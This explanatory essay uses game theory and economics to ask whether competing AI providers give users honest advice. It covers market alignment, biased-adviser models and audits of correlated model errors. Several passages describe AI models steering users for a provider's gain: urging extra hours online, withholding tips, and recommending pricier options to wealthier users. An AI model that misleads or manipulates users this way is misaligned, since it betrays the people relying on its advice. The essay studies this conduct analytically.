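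Yet she gets 1 in every equilibrium. In a bad hour, the mildly biased provider gets 0.6 if she stops and 0.4 if she continues, so it wants her to make the right choice every time. It gets 0.72 from honest advice, its highest possible payoff, and 0.66 in the bad equilibrium. It will therefore deploy an honest model whenever she would otherwise get less than 1, and she will use that model, provided it has as much information as the others.

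The bias matters only if it is large enough to change what the provider wants her to do. If a provider puts a weight of b on her continuing and 1 − b on her utility, it wants her to stop in a bad hour as long as b is below ½. A market of a hundred providers that all lean the same way could still serve her well if just one of them leaned only slightly.

She can also do well if the providers have to compete for what they gain from misleading her. In the example, every provider profits from the extra hour, even if she spends it with a rival. That assumption fits a benefit shared across the industry, but not income that goes only to the company whose product she is using. Suppose instead that each provider gets the 0.6 only when she continues with its own model. In the bad equilibrium, a provider she isn't using gets 0.28. By offering slightly better advice, it could win her and the income from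 her extra hours, for a total of nearly 0.64. Its rivals could then do the same, and this would go on until the advice was honest, much as shops undercut each other's prices.

Competition can still help a user even when all AI companies want more of her time. If each wants that time for itself, it has a reason to serve her better than its rivals do, as long as she notices which advice is better. She can easily notice a difference between two prices, but she may not notice that a pleasant hour was wasted.

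Economists have also found that honest advice can arise without the market alignment condition. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) analyzes senders who are unsure of each other's preferences and a receiver who listens to only one of them. Competition can force these senders to disclose everything if each has some chance of being perfectly aligned with the receiver.

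### A change that every provider would accept

Harsanyi's theorem links the market alignment condition to the changes that every provider would accept. This link relies on Farkas's lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities.

A change here means moving probability from some rows of the utility table to others, for example from "stop, bad hour" to "continue, bad hour". By the lemma, either the user's utility is a non-negative weighted sum of the providers' utilities plus a constant, or some change lowers her utility without lowering any provider's, but not both.

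Each utility function can be pictured as an arrow. The non-negative weighted sums of the providers' arrows fill a cone. If the user's arrow lies outside the cone, a flat surface can separate the two, and one of the two directions at right angles to that surface is a change that hurts her and none of the providers. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) applies the lemma in this way to a group of two parties, and keeps the step in that direction small enough to lead from one available gamble to another. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later economists proved the theorem in several other ways.

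The worst change of this kind also determines the alignment error, which by Nascimento's theorem is half of what the user loses from that change. When only the usual providers are in the market, each gains 0.2 if she is persuaded to continue in a bad hour, and she loses 1. The error is therefore ½, its maximum, and the theorem guarantees her nothing.

The mildly biased provider would object to that change because it would lose 0.2. But it would accept a package in which the user continues in five bad hours when she would have stopped and one good hour she would have missed. It loses 0.2 five times and gains 1 once, so it comes out even. The usual providers gain. The user loses 5 and gains 1, an average loss of ⅔ per hour, which gives the error of ⅓.

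This also explains why she isn't harmed when the condition fails. The package is possible only if she is already missing some good hours, and a user with honest advice isn't missing any. The condition rules out harmful changes from every starting point, including many that a working market would never reach.

To find out whether competition protects the users of real AI products, one could start by looking for changes that users would regret and every provider would welcome.

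### Errors that go together

Providers can also share biases by accident. Suppose developers aim at the user's goals and miss at random, and the user has ten possible actions in a world with ten possible states. For an alignment error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability, the formula of Collina and colleagues gives 415 providers. This figure assumes that the developers' errors are independent.

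Suppose instead that any two providers' errors have a correlation of ρ. If each error has a variance of v, the average of k errors has a variance of

v × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

For independent errors it would be v/k. So k correlated providers reduce the error only as much as this number of independent ones:

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The formula comes from survey research, where people from the same household or town tend to give similar answers. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who published it in 1965.

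*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a limit for panels of AI judges: however many there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ independent judges, where ρ is the correlation between them. The same limit applies to providers. With a correlation of only 0.1, 415 providers count as fewer than ten independent ones, and a million count as no more than ten. For a million to count as 415, their correlation would have to be below 0.0024.

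*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that equally correlated errors can each be treated as the sum of a common part and an independent part, where the correlation, ρ, is the common part's share of the variance. These parts correspond to the shared and specific biases described earlier. Averaging over more providers reduces the independent part but not the common part. Suppose each provider's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the correlation between any two providers' errors is 0.4. The average error of ten providers would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 if their errors were independent, but with this correlation it stays above 0.126 no matter how many providers are added.

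Correlations of this size are realistic for language models' mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models acting as judges had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent judges. The first five were already worth almost two, and no number of similar models would be worth more than 2.6. The study of software packages found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are more accurate and when they come from the same developer.

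These studies measured wrong answers to questions, not differences between what a provider wants and what its users want. Highly correlated errors also do little harm if they are small. But the results make it hard to argue that the condition will hold because errors are independent.

### Why no agreement is needed

A hundred companies can all give the same bad advice without conspiring, as the providers in the example do. A price-fixing cartel needs an agreement, or at least a credible threat of retaliation, because each member could gain by secretly undercutting the others. Providers in the bad equilibrium need neither, because a provider that became more honest would only reduce its own payoff.

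The usual remedies for collusion therefore don't work. Forbidding the providers to communicate doesn't help, because they lean the same way without coordinating. Splitting one of them into ten companies produces ten providers with the same bias.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) compares what competing senders reveal with what the same senders would reveal if they colluded. It shows that competition can increase or reduce the information a receiver gets, and it identifies the condition on the senders' available information under which competition never leaves the receiver with less than collusion would. Even that guarantee would do little for the user in the example, because a cartel of the providers would choose the same model that each of them already deploys in the bad equilibrium.

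Companies at different levels of a market can also harm consumers together without agreeing to do so. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated an online shop in which an AI agent buys for consumers. The agent has known weaknesses, such as a strong preference for products at the top of a list. The platform decides how to rank the products, and six competing sellers decide how to describe them and how much to bid for a better position. The platform and the sellers learn by trial and error over 20,000 rounds without communicating.

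When both the platform and the sellers learned, consumers' average benefit (product quality minus price) fell by 37.1 percent compared with a fair market, and it fell in all 100 runs of the simulation. When only the platform learned, the benefit fell by 27 percent. When only the sellers learned, it rose by 9.6 percent, because the better sellers were able to put more work into their descriptions. Each side's behaviour made the other's more harmful. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion* and argues that antitrust law is poorly equipped to deal with it because enforcement usually requires evidence of coordination.

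The shopping agent was a formula fitted to measured biases of language models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real shops. Others exploit the AI in this market, whereas the AI providers do the exploiting in the example with another hour, but in both cases each company does what is best for itself and has no reason to stop.

Competition among the six sellers did not protect consumers from the platform. In a further test, Affonso fixed the platform's ranking rule and let only the sellers learn. Their tactics harmed consumers when the platform ranked products purely by the sellers' bids, but not when quality counted for even a third of the ranking. A rule about rankings could therefore have prevented harm that a ban on agreements would not have prevented.

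## What did economists already know about advisers with the same bias?

Economists had studied biased advisers for decades before anyone applied the theory to AI. Many of their results depend on whether the advisers have the same bias. The results also depend on whether advisers can prove what they say, can only assert it, or commit in advance to how they will gather evidence.

### Advisers who can prove what they say

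In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition among interested parties reveals all the relevant information. The parties in their model can withhold facts but can't falsify them, like a car seller who can hide an inspection report but can't forge one.

A sophisticated decision-maker may not need competition. Suppose the three drug makers' models can prove that a case is severe by pointing to a test result. All three makers want the doctor to prescribe, so their models show her the proof whenever it exists. She knows that the proof is possible and which way the makers lean, so if she is shown nothing, she concludes that the case is mild and doesn't prescribe, and the makers' shared bias doesn't hurt her.

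A doctor who has never heard of the test can't draw that conclusion, and adding more drug makers wouldn't help her. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is generally not enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed decision-maker, but can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is. For instance, an insurer that pays for the drugs would want to show the doctor which cases are mild.

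### Advisers who can only assert it

Economists call advice *cheap talk* when the adviser learns the facts first and can then say anything without penalty. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the case of a single adviser. Suppose the right dose of a drug is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 milligrams, and the drug's maker always wants the doctor to give 10 milligrams more than the right dose. If the doctor believed the maker's exact figures, the maker would add 10 to each, and if she subtracted 10 to correct for this, the maker would add 20.

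The maker can credibly tell her only whether the right dose is above or below 30. She then gives the middle of that range, which is 65 or 15. When the right dose is exactly 30, the maker wants 40, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to lie when the right dose is above or below 30.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, added a second expert, who speaks after the first. The decision-maker never gains from consulting both experts instead of just the better one if they are biased in the same direction, but she always does if they are biased in opposite directions. In that case, she still doesn't learn everything in one round, but she can if the experts can rebut each other.

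An expert will correct another expert's exaggeration only if the exaggeration would hurt him. If one drug maker overstates the dose by 5, a second maker that also wants higher doses has no reason to object, but an insurer that wants lower doses does.

A decision-maker can keep experts with the same bias honest if they report at the same time. The doctor can ask two makers for the dose and use the lower figure. If one maker is truthful, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the doctor ignores the higher figure. However, *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 1999) showed that this arrangement is fragile. If the makers occasionally make honest mistakes, the lower figure may be the wrong one. The doctor should then choose a dose between the two, which gives the makers a reason to exaggerate. The makers could also agree to add 10 each, which would give both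 exactly what they want.

### Advisers biased in different directions

Battaglini's main result concerns decisions with more than one dimension. Suppose a town must decide how much to spend on roads and schools. A road lobby wants more spent on roads than the town needs, but agrees with the town about schools. A builders' association wants the town to overspend on both by the same amount. Both advisers know the right budget but can't prove it.

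The town can learn the right budget by asking the builders how much to spend on roads and the road lobby how much to spend in total. If the lobby overstates the total, the extra money goes to schools, where the lobby doesn't want it. If the builders overstate the roads figure, they only move money from schools to roads, which gains them nothing. Each adviser therefore does best to tell the truth if the other does.

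On a graph with roads on the horizontal axis and schools on the vertical axis, the right budget is a point and each adviser's bias is an arrow starting from it. The lobby's arrow points right, and the builders' arrow points up and to the right. The town designs its questions so that each adviser can move the decision only along a line at right angles to its arrow. The lobby can move it up or down, and the builders can move it along a diagonal that slopes down to the right. The point each adviser likes best on its line is the right budget.

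This works whenever the arrows don't lie along the same line, however long they are and however small the angle between them. If they are parallel, the two lines at right angles to them coincide, so the town can trust both advisers only about the same thing and has no reliable advice about the rest.

Battaglini's condition concerns the ordinary linear span, while the market alignment condition concerns the non-negative span. If each adviser's loss grows with the squared distance from its preferred budget, a weighted mix of the advisers' interests matches the town's only when their weighted arrows cancel. Two advisers' arrows can cancel only if they point in exactly opposite directions, but Battaglini's method fails when the arrows lie along one line and works when they are at an angle. With two biased advisers, the two conditions therefore can't both hold. The road lobby and the builders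 both want the town to overspend, but the town can still get the right budget from them by choosing what to ask each one.

Battaglini's method has trouble when the options are limited. In *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) consider a fixed budget for education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants to spend too much on education, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend too much on the military. Under the method, the policymaker would ask each analyst about the other's favourite item, but the two figures could add up to more than the whole budget. She would then have to choose some other budget, which might reward one of them for lying.

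Ambrus and Takahashi found that when the analysts' biases are large, full honesty is possible only if those biases are similar, because the policymaker can then respond to contradictory reports with a choice that both analysts dislike. This is the same kind of arrangement as using the lower of two doses, and it is fragile for similar reasons.

### Advisers who commit to their evidence

In the models closest to the AI theory, senders choose what evidence to produce before they know what it will show. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example in which competition between such senders leaves consumers with less information. Two companies, A and B, each sell a drug that has a 20 percent chance of working well for any given patient. Half of patients buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each company can publish either full information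 about its own drug or none. The table shows the share of patients who buy from each company.

| | B publishes nothing | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A publishes nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| A publishes | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, they would both publish, because informed patients buy more drugs in total.

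Competition reduces information here because neither company can publish information about the other's drug. Gentzkow and Kamenica rule out such a loss when each sender, acting alone, can add whatever the senders could have revealed together. If colluding senders would reveal more than competing ones, at least one of them must prefer that outcome, and under this condition it could bring the outcome about by itself.

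When all senders also have access to the same evidence, an outcome can occur in equilibrium exactly when no sender would like to reveal anything more. A new sender can therefore rule out an outcome only if it would gain from adding information that the existing senders prefer to withhold. If it has the same interests as an existing sender, it has no such information to add and rules out no further outcomes.

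These results assume that the senders act simultaneously and don't choose at random. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion*, Fei Li and Peter Norman showed in 2018 that adding senders can reduce information if such assumptions fail. Gentzkow and Kamenica describe how this can happen when senders take turns. Suppose a yoghurt company wants to advertise that its product is low in fat, but knows that a rival would respond by publicising the product's sugar content. The rival's yoghurt is sweet too, so the rival won't raise the subject unprompted. The first company therefore stays silent, and consumers learn less than they would if it had no rival.

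*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) found that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each sender may disclose less because others are disclosing, and adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off.

Laboratory evidence on competition is more encouraging. In *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, Wenhao Wu and Bohan Ye found that two competing senders who took turns revealed more in total than a single sender did.

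### Full disclosure without market alignment

*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* shows how direct opposition leads advisers to reveal the truth. In the earlier court example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants only convictions and the defence lawyer only acquittals. Either lawyer can reveal everything, which ensures that the judge convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants. Since one lawyer's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than that in equilibrium.

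Suppose the defence lawyer tries to do better with evidence that clears all the innocent defendants and three of the guilty. The prosecutor can commission a separate test that incriminates all the guilty and three of the innocent. Of the defendants the defence cleared, this test incriminates three guilty and three innocent, so the judge is just willing to convict all six. Together with the other 27 guilty defendants, that makes 33 convictions, compared with 30 if the defence lawyer had revealed everything. The other lawyer can exploit any gap in the evidence in this way, so only full disclosure is stable.

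These lawyers fail the market alignment condition as badly as possible. Neither cares whether a defendant is guilty, so no mix of their interests depends on guilt, and the alignment error is ½. The judge still reaches the right verdict every time. Direct opposition can thus protect a user even if no provider cares about her. It is enough for some providers to be directly opposed, whatever the others want.

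Collina and colleagues point out that this theorem guarantees full disclosure only if the receiver has a different best action in every state, which is rare when there are many states and few actions. But *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* also shows that the receiver typically learns enough to take her best action, and she has no use for further details.

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* relies instead on uncertainty about the senders. In its main example, a policy is equally likely to be good or bad, and a policymaker must choose one of two experts to consult. Suppose each expert has a 10 percent chance of sharing her goals and a 90 percent chance of wanting the policy adopted whether it is good or bad. The experts commit to how they will advise her before they learn their own goals.

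If the decision-maker relies on an expert whose advice is sometimes wrong, the other expert can win her over by copying that advice and correcting a few of the errors. He makes the corrections only in cases where he turns out to share her interests, so he loses nothing. This competition can stop only when the advice has no errors left, and she then makes the right decision every time. The result holds for any chance of shared interests above zero, however small. If the chance is zero, both experts can recommend the policy every time, and she is right only half the time.

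The decision maker may do worse by listening to both experts. In one equilibrium when she does, each expert recommends the policy unless he shares her interests and knows the policy is bad. She therefore adopts a bad policy whenever both experts are biased, and is right about 60 percent of the time. A biased expert has no reason to improve his advice, because she isn't choosing between him and the other expert.

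### When the opponent is too weak to help

Opposed interests may not help if one side has too few resources. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (Gundogan and Bastopcu, 2026) studies senders who always tell the truth but choose when to report. For example, a driver might want to know whether a toll road is jammed, which it is 60 percent of the time. The toll company wants her to think the road is clear, and a railway wants her to think it is jammed. She either goes by the latest report or ignores all reports and assumes a jam.

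The toll company has to report jams often enough to make its reports worth following. In one of the paper's examples, it can send reports at a rate of up to 2 per unit of time, and the driver needs jam reports at a rate of 1. If the railway stays silent, the company divides its capacity equally between jams and clear roads, and the driver thinks the road is clear 40 percent of the time. If the railway reported jams at a rate of 1, the company could stop reporting them and use all its capacity to report clear roads. The driver would then think the road is clear 53 percent of the time, which is worse for the railway than silence.

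The railway gains by reporting only if it can send more than 2 reports per unit of time. Below that threshold it stays silent, and the driver is right 60 percent of the time, the same as if she ignored every report. At the threshold, the railway is indifferent, but its reports would raise her accuracy to 66 percent. As the railway's capacity grows further, her accuracy approaches 76 percent. If the toll company's own capacity is below about 1.16, the railway never gains by reporting, however large its capacity.

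The driver in this model learns nothing from silence, and a more sophisticated driver might do better. But the example suggests that a small AI provider with opposing interests may not protect users from a large one, even if everything the small provider tells them is true.

### What applies to AI providers

A deployed AI model is more like a commitment to evidence than like cheap talk, so its provider can win users by making it honest. Krishna and Morgan's experts can't do this, because they decide what to say each time. Commitment can help the receiver when senders compete. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* gives an example in which two lobbyists can't convey anything to a regulator if they can't commit. If they can commit and the regulator chooses between them, they have to tell him everything he needs.

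Milgrom and Roberts's result is relevant when users can check what an AI model produces, such as a computer program that must pass a test or a quotation from a public document. A suspicious user may not even need a second provider in these cases. But this only works if she knows what the model could have shown her, which is difficult when it has much more information than she does. Advice on whether to take a drug or spend another hour online is much harder to verify than a quotation.

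Most of the older theories allow each adviser a single message. In longer conversations with several AI models, a user can set up the rebuttals that Krishna and Morgan describe herself. If she knows a provider's interests, she can also follow Battaglini and ask its model about a matter in which the provider has no stake. The doctor could ask the model from the maker of drug A to compare drugs B and C. But she couldn't learn this way which patients need no drug, because every maker has a stake in that question.

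## Can the market serve some users and fail others?

The discussion so far has covered only a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. Real users want different things, and the same providers can disagree about what one user should do while agreeing about what another should do.

The three drug makers in the earlier example would all like doctors to prescribe more drugs. This shared interest doesn't harm a hospital specialist who sees only severe cases, because all her patients need a drug anyway. She only has to decide which one, and the makers' biases about that choice cancel out. On average, the makers get 0.83 when she prescribes the right drug and 0.53 when she prescribes a wrong one. Doubling these figures and subtracting two thirds gives her own utilities, 1 and 0.4. A family doctor also sees mild cases, and every maker would rather she prescribed drugs for those too.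 Competition guarantees perfect advice in a market of specialists, but in a market of family doctors it allows an equilibrium in which they get 0.9 instead of 1.

An average can hide this. If there were nine specialists for every family doctor, doctors could get 0.99 on average while every family doctor got bad advice about mild cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) gives the example of three employers that each wrongly reject 20 percent of strong candidates. If all three reject the same people, those people get no offer, but if they reject different people, everyone gets one. The real systems the study examined all failed the same people more often than independent errors would explain. When one commercial system improved, only about 10 percent of the improvement, on average, came in cases that all the others got wrong.

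Chatbots from different companies can also share a bias against the same group. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked 2024 models from four companies what salary a job applicant should request. The models suggested significantly more to a "male Asian expatriate" than to a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. The experiment measured the models' answers, not the companies' interests, but the refugee would have gained little by trying a rival's model.

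### The condition for each user

Collina and colleagues apply the condition to each user separately in their paper on markets with many users. Each user picks the model that serves her best, and each provider cares about what all the users do. The results depend on whether providers can treat users differently.

In the *personalised game*, a provider can deploy a different model for each user, and each user sees only the models meant for her. This resembles a chatbot that builds up a profile of its user. In the *anonymous game*, each provider deploys one model that follows the same rule for everyone, like an open-weight model that anyone can download.

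*Weak market alignment* has two parts. First, it must be possible to split each provider's utility into parts that each concern one user:

Uᵢ ≈ λᵢ₁Fᵢ₁ + λᵢ₂Fᵢ₂ + … + λᵢₙFᵢₙ + a constant

Here Fᵢⱼ rates what user j does from provider i's point of view, and λᵢⱼ is how much provider i cares about her. Second, each user's utility must be a non-negative mix of the parts that concern her:

uⱼ ≈ w₁ⱼF₁ⱼ + w₂ⱼF₂ⱼ + … + wₖⱼFₖⱼ + a constant

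The weights can differ between users, so a provider can be important in one user's mix and absent from another's. A provider can be part of a user's mix only if it cares at all about what she does.

Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the personalised game, each user gets at least her benchmark minus 2εᵤ, minus 2εₚ times the sum of her wᵢⱼ/λᵢⱼ, where εₚ is the largest error in the first approximation and εᵤ is the largest in the second. The proof repeats the single-user argument for each user. If a provider improves only one user's model, only her behaviour changes, so the terms for the other users drop out of the calculation.

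The last term can be large for a minor customer of a big company. Suppose two providers each care equally about a thousand users, so that each λᵢⱼ is 0.001, and each provider has a weight of ½ in a user's mix. To keep the term below 0.1, εₚ must be below 0.00005. Each provider's interests must therefore split almost perfectly into separate parts, one for each user. They don't split this way if a company's gain from one person's choice depends on what others choose, as when a messaging app profits more from a new member whose friends have already joined.

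### One model for everyone

Collina and colleagues ended their first paper by suggesting that one fixed set of models might serve many different users at once, because each person can use the models in her own way. They later showed that weak market alignment doesn't guarantee this.

The counterexample has two providers and two users. To illustrate it, suppose Ann and Ben each have money to invest. One of 20 shares, all equally likely, is about to rise sharply, and both providers know which. For either user, buying that share is worth 1, buying another is worth nothing, and leaving the money in savings is worth 0.1. The first provider manages Ann's investments and holds Ben's savings. It gets 0.25 if Ann buys the right share and 0.75 if Ben leaves his money in savings. The second manages Ben's investments and holds Ann's savings, so it gets 0.25 if Ben buys the right share and 0.75 if Ann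 leaves her money in savings.

| What the investors do | Ann | Ben | First provider | Second provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both save | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Both buy the right share | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only Ann buys it, Ben saves | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only Ben buys it, Ann saves | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Weak market alignment holds exactly. One provider wants Ann to buy the right share, and the other wants her to save. Her own utility is a weighted sum of these two interests, with weights of 1 and 0.1. The same is true of Ben.

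If each provider has to offer both investors the same model, Ben learns whatever Ann learns. Since Ann and Ben also have the same goals, they act alike, and the outcomes in the last two rows of the table can't occur. Both providers prefer the first row to the second, so having to offer both investors the same model gives the providers a shared bias, even though their interests are otherwise opposed.

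If neither provider reveals anything, a share picked at random is worth 0.05 and saving is worth 0.1, so both investors save. A provider whose advice led them to buy with probability p would get at most 0.25p + 0.75(1 − p), which is less than the 0.75 it gets by staying silent. Silence is therefore an equilibrium, and each investor gets 0.1 instead of 1. It wouldn't help for the models to ask who is using them, because Ben would say he was Ann.

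As in the market for another hour, honest advice from both providers is also an equilibrium, but both prefer the silent one.

With personalised models, the first provider can tell Ann about the share without telling Ben. This raises its payoff from 0.75 to 1 if the other provider stays silent, and from 0 to 0.25 if it doesn't. The second provider has the same reason to tell Ben. Both investors therefore learn which share to buy, and each provider ends up with 0.25. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result by the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives, in which firms that can charge each customer a different price compete away their own profits. The providers here would be better off if neither could personalise its model. The investors benefit only if Ann keeps the tip to herself, since the first provider wouldn't give it to her if she were going to pass it on to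 Ben.

### A stronger condition

Collina and colleagues can guarantee good results with anonymous models under *strong market alignment*. This requires each provider's utility to be a non-negative mix of the users' utilities:

Uᵢ ≈ λᵢ₁u₁ + λᵢ₂u₂ + … + λᵢₙuₙ + a constant

Every user must also receive positive weight from at least one provider. Such a provider may favour some users over others, but it has no other aims. Ann and Ben's providers fail this test because each gains when the other's client misses out. The drug makers fail it too, since each gains when its own drug goes to the wrong patient. Strong market alignment implies weak market alignment, but not the reverse, and it is harder to meet in survey data.

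Suppose one model can be the best for every user at once, for example by disclosing all that its provider knows. A provider that cares only about some weighted mix of its users' welfare then has a strong incentive to deploy it. In every equilibrium, each user gets at least her benchmark minus 2ε/λ*, where ε is the error in the approximation above and λ* is the largest weight that any of these providers gives her. The guarantee is weakest for users to whom every provider gives little weight. If a user's largest weight is 0.05, an error of 0.01 puts her guarantee 0.4 below her benchmark.

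If no single model is best for everyone, a provider can use the first exchange to ask the user who she is and then give her the conversation that suits her best. Unlike Ben, she has no reason to lie, because the true answer gets her the best advice on offer. The guarantee is then weaker, and how much weaker depends on what the exchange used for the question would otherwise have been worth.

### Which providers count, and what they know

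As with a single user, only a subset of the providers has to meet either condition, so one newcomer, such as a public provider, might complete a subset that protects users. Providers outside the subset can't block an improvement that a member wants to make, and they can win a user away only by offering her something at least as good. The proof for personalised models treats each user separately, so different subsets can protect different people.

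The benchmark includes only information that every provider in the subset can supply, because any of them might be the one that has to make the improvement. Suppose one company's medical test is right 95 percent of the time and another's is right 80 percent of the time, whichever condition the patient has. The first company can imitate the weaker test by reversing one result in six at random, but the second has no way to raise its test's accuracy to 95 percent. The benchmark is then what an aligned provider could do with the weaker test. If several subsets meet the condition, a user can rely on whichever gives her the best guarantee.

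The benchmark also differs between users. For doctors who treat a rare illness that only one company has data on, the theorem may guarantee no more than they could achieve on their own, no matter how closely the companies' interests match theirs.

People who write less fluent English may have a lower benchmark too. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, gave 34 open-weight models 5,000 writing requests that varied in fluency. For each feature of the request that mattered, such as vocabulary or organisation, one more point on a four-point scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small, but they add up when a request is weak in several ways. They can occur without any company wanting to give these users worse answers. If no company can do better, the shortfall counts as a lower benchmark under the theory, and a market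 can meet its guarantee while serving these users worse than others.

### When a new user arrives

Anonymous models can also stop serving someone because of who else starts using them. In a simplified version of the investment example, Ann is the only user, and the only provider's utility is half of hers. One of two shares will rise sharply, and leaving her money in savings is now worth ⅔. The provider tells her which share to buy, and she gets 1.

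Then Ben arrives, with the same goals and lack of information as Ann, and the provider holds his savings. The provider's payoff becomes half of what it was before, plus 0.5 if Ben saves. If the provider reveals the share, both investors buy and it gets 0.25. If it says nothing, both save and it gets ⅔. It therefore stops giving advice, and Ann's utility falls to ⅔ although she hasn't changed.

Collina and colleagues prove that other users can't weaken a user's guarantee when providers personalise their models. The provider can keep advising Ann while telling Ben nothing. Similarly, the arrival of family doctors would not weaken the specialists' guarantee if the drug makers offered each doctor her own model.

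### What personalisation doesn't fix

These results still assume that each user can judge the models she is offered. Personalisation makes that harder. A reviewer or a friend who tries the same product gets a different model, so each user has to learn mainly from her own experience.

*Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models platforms that exaggerate how well their products suit a user, whose AI agent learns the truth only about what she consumes. If the agent believes every description, there is an equilibrium in which all platforms make the strongest possible claim and she chooses at random. An agent that keeps a record of past exaggeration does better, but it can be slow to learn, because it has to learn about each platform separately and the experience it needs grows in proportion to the number of platforms.

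In one case, a user who has a platform worth 0.5 to her gains access to 19 more, one worth 1 and 18 worth nothing. If all 20 make the strongest claim, she averages at most 0.15 over her first ten choices. Unlike the platforms in this model, which can't improve what they sell, an AI provider can improve its advice, but it has less reason to if users take that long to notice.

Some users also misjudge their own future behaviour. *The Depth and Reach of Exploitation* (Balzer and Young, 2026) describes a borrower who expects to repay early, chooses a loan with low minimum repayments, and then pays only the minimum. A monopolist has some reason to offer gentler terms, because harsher ones would lead more borrowers to study the contract and avoid it. A competing lender can't offer gentler terms, because they would look less attractive to the naive borrower, who would go elsewhere. Competition returns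 the lenders' profits to borrowers, but it can deepen the exploitation, sometimes by enough to leave borrowers worse off overall. Borrowers who predict their own behaviour correctly get a suitable loan from the same market.

A personalised bias can be invisible to the person it affects. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models access to the emails and profiles of invented users who all made the same requests. Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to the wealthier users. The gap with Claude Opus 4.8 was $198 for a flight and $284 a month for health insurance. Priyanshu and colleagues note that the gap alone doesn't show harm, since richer people may want better seats. But some models still took wealth into account when the user had asked for the cheapest option. A wealthy user could switch to one of the five models without the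 systematic gap, but she would first have to know what her current model recommends to poorer people.

Personalisation does not protect users from a bias that all providers have towards everyone, even if those users judge every model perfectly. It can make matters worse, because it lets providers fit their bad advice to each person. Take the user deciding whether to spend another hour online, for whom 30 percent of hours are good, and add a second user for whom 45 percent are. If each provider must treat them alike, it still does best by recommending that they continue in three sevenths of bad hours, because the first user would stop listening if it did so more often. The second user then makes the right choice 76 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent on her own. With personalised models, providers can recommend continuing in nine elevenths of bad hours for her alone. She is still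 just willing to follow the advice, but she is right only 55 percent of the time, and no provider gains by offering her anything better.

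## Has the condition been tested on real models?

Whether competition protects users depends on how providers' interests relate to users' interests. Collina and colleagues tested the market alignment condition on language models in both of their papers and also simulated small markets. In their tests, a weighted mix of several models generally matched a user's preferences better than any single model did. However, most of these tests could not have detected a bias shared by all the models. A later audit of models from six companies found signs of such a bias.

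### One model under a hundred prompts

In the first test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini played both the user and the providers. To represent the user, Collina and colleagues told the model to judge like an everyday person with common sense. It then scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the public ETHICS dataset from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right). To represent 100 providers who try but fail to match the user's values, they had a related model reword the instructions 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version.

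The second test used MovieLens, a public database of film ratings. The user's utility for each film was the average rating that real people gave it. The providers were again 100 versions of one prompt, which told the model to rate films like an average viewer.

A mix can always fit at least as well as the best single variant on the data used to choose its weights, because it can put all its weight on that variant. Collina and colleagues therefore used four fifths of the items to choose the weights and the rest to measure the error. With all 100 variants, the best non-negative mix had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single variant's on ETHICS and 75 percent lower on MovieLens. The square root of this error, which reflects the typical gap between the mix's scores and the user's, was about 31 percent lower on ETHICS and 50 percent lower on MovieLens. On average, the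 mix used only 18 variants for ETHICS and 26 for MovieLens.

The results were similar when the variants came from six quite different roles, such as a utilitarian philosopher and a legal analyst for the moral scenarios, or fans of six genres for the films.

### Survey answers from nine models

A third test compared real people with a wider range of models. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had asked nine language models 1,498 questions from American opinion polls. Collina and colleagues took random samples of 50 poll respondents and tried to reproduce each person's answers from a mix of the models' answers. A respondent's utility was 1 for the answer she gave and 0 for the others, and a model's utility was the probability it assigned to each answer. The best mix with non-negative weights consistently fit better than the best single model,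 and the fit generally improved as they added models.

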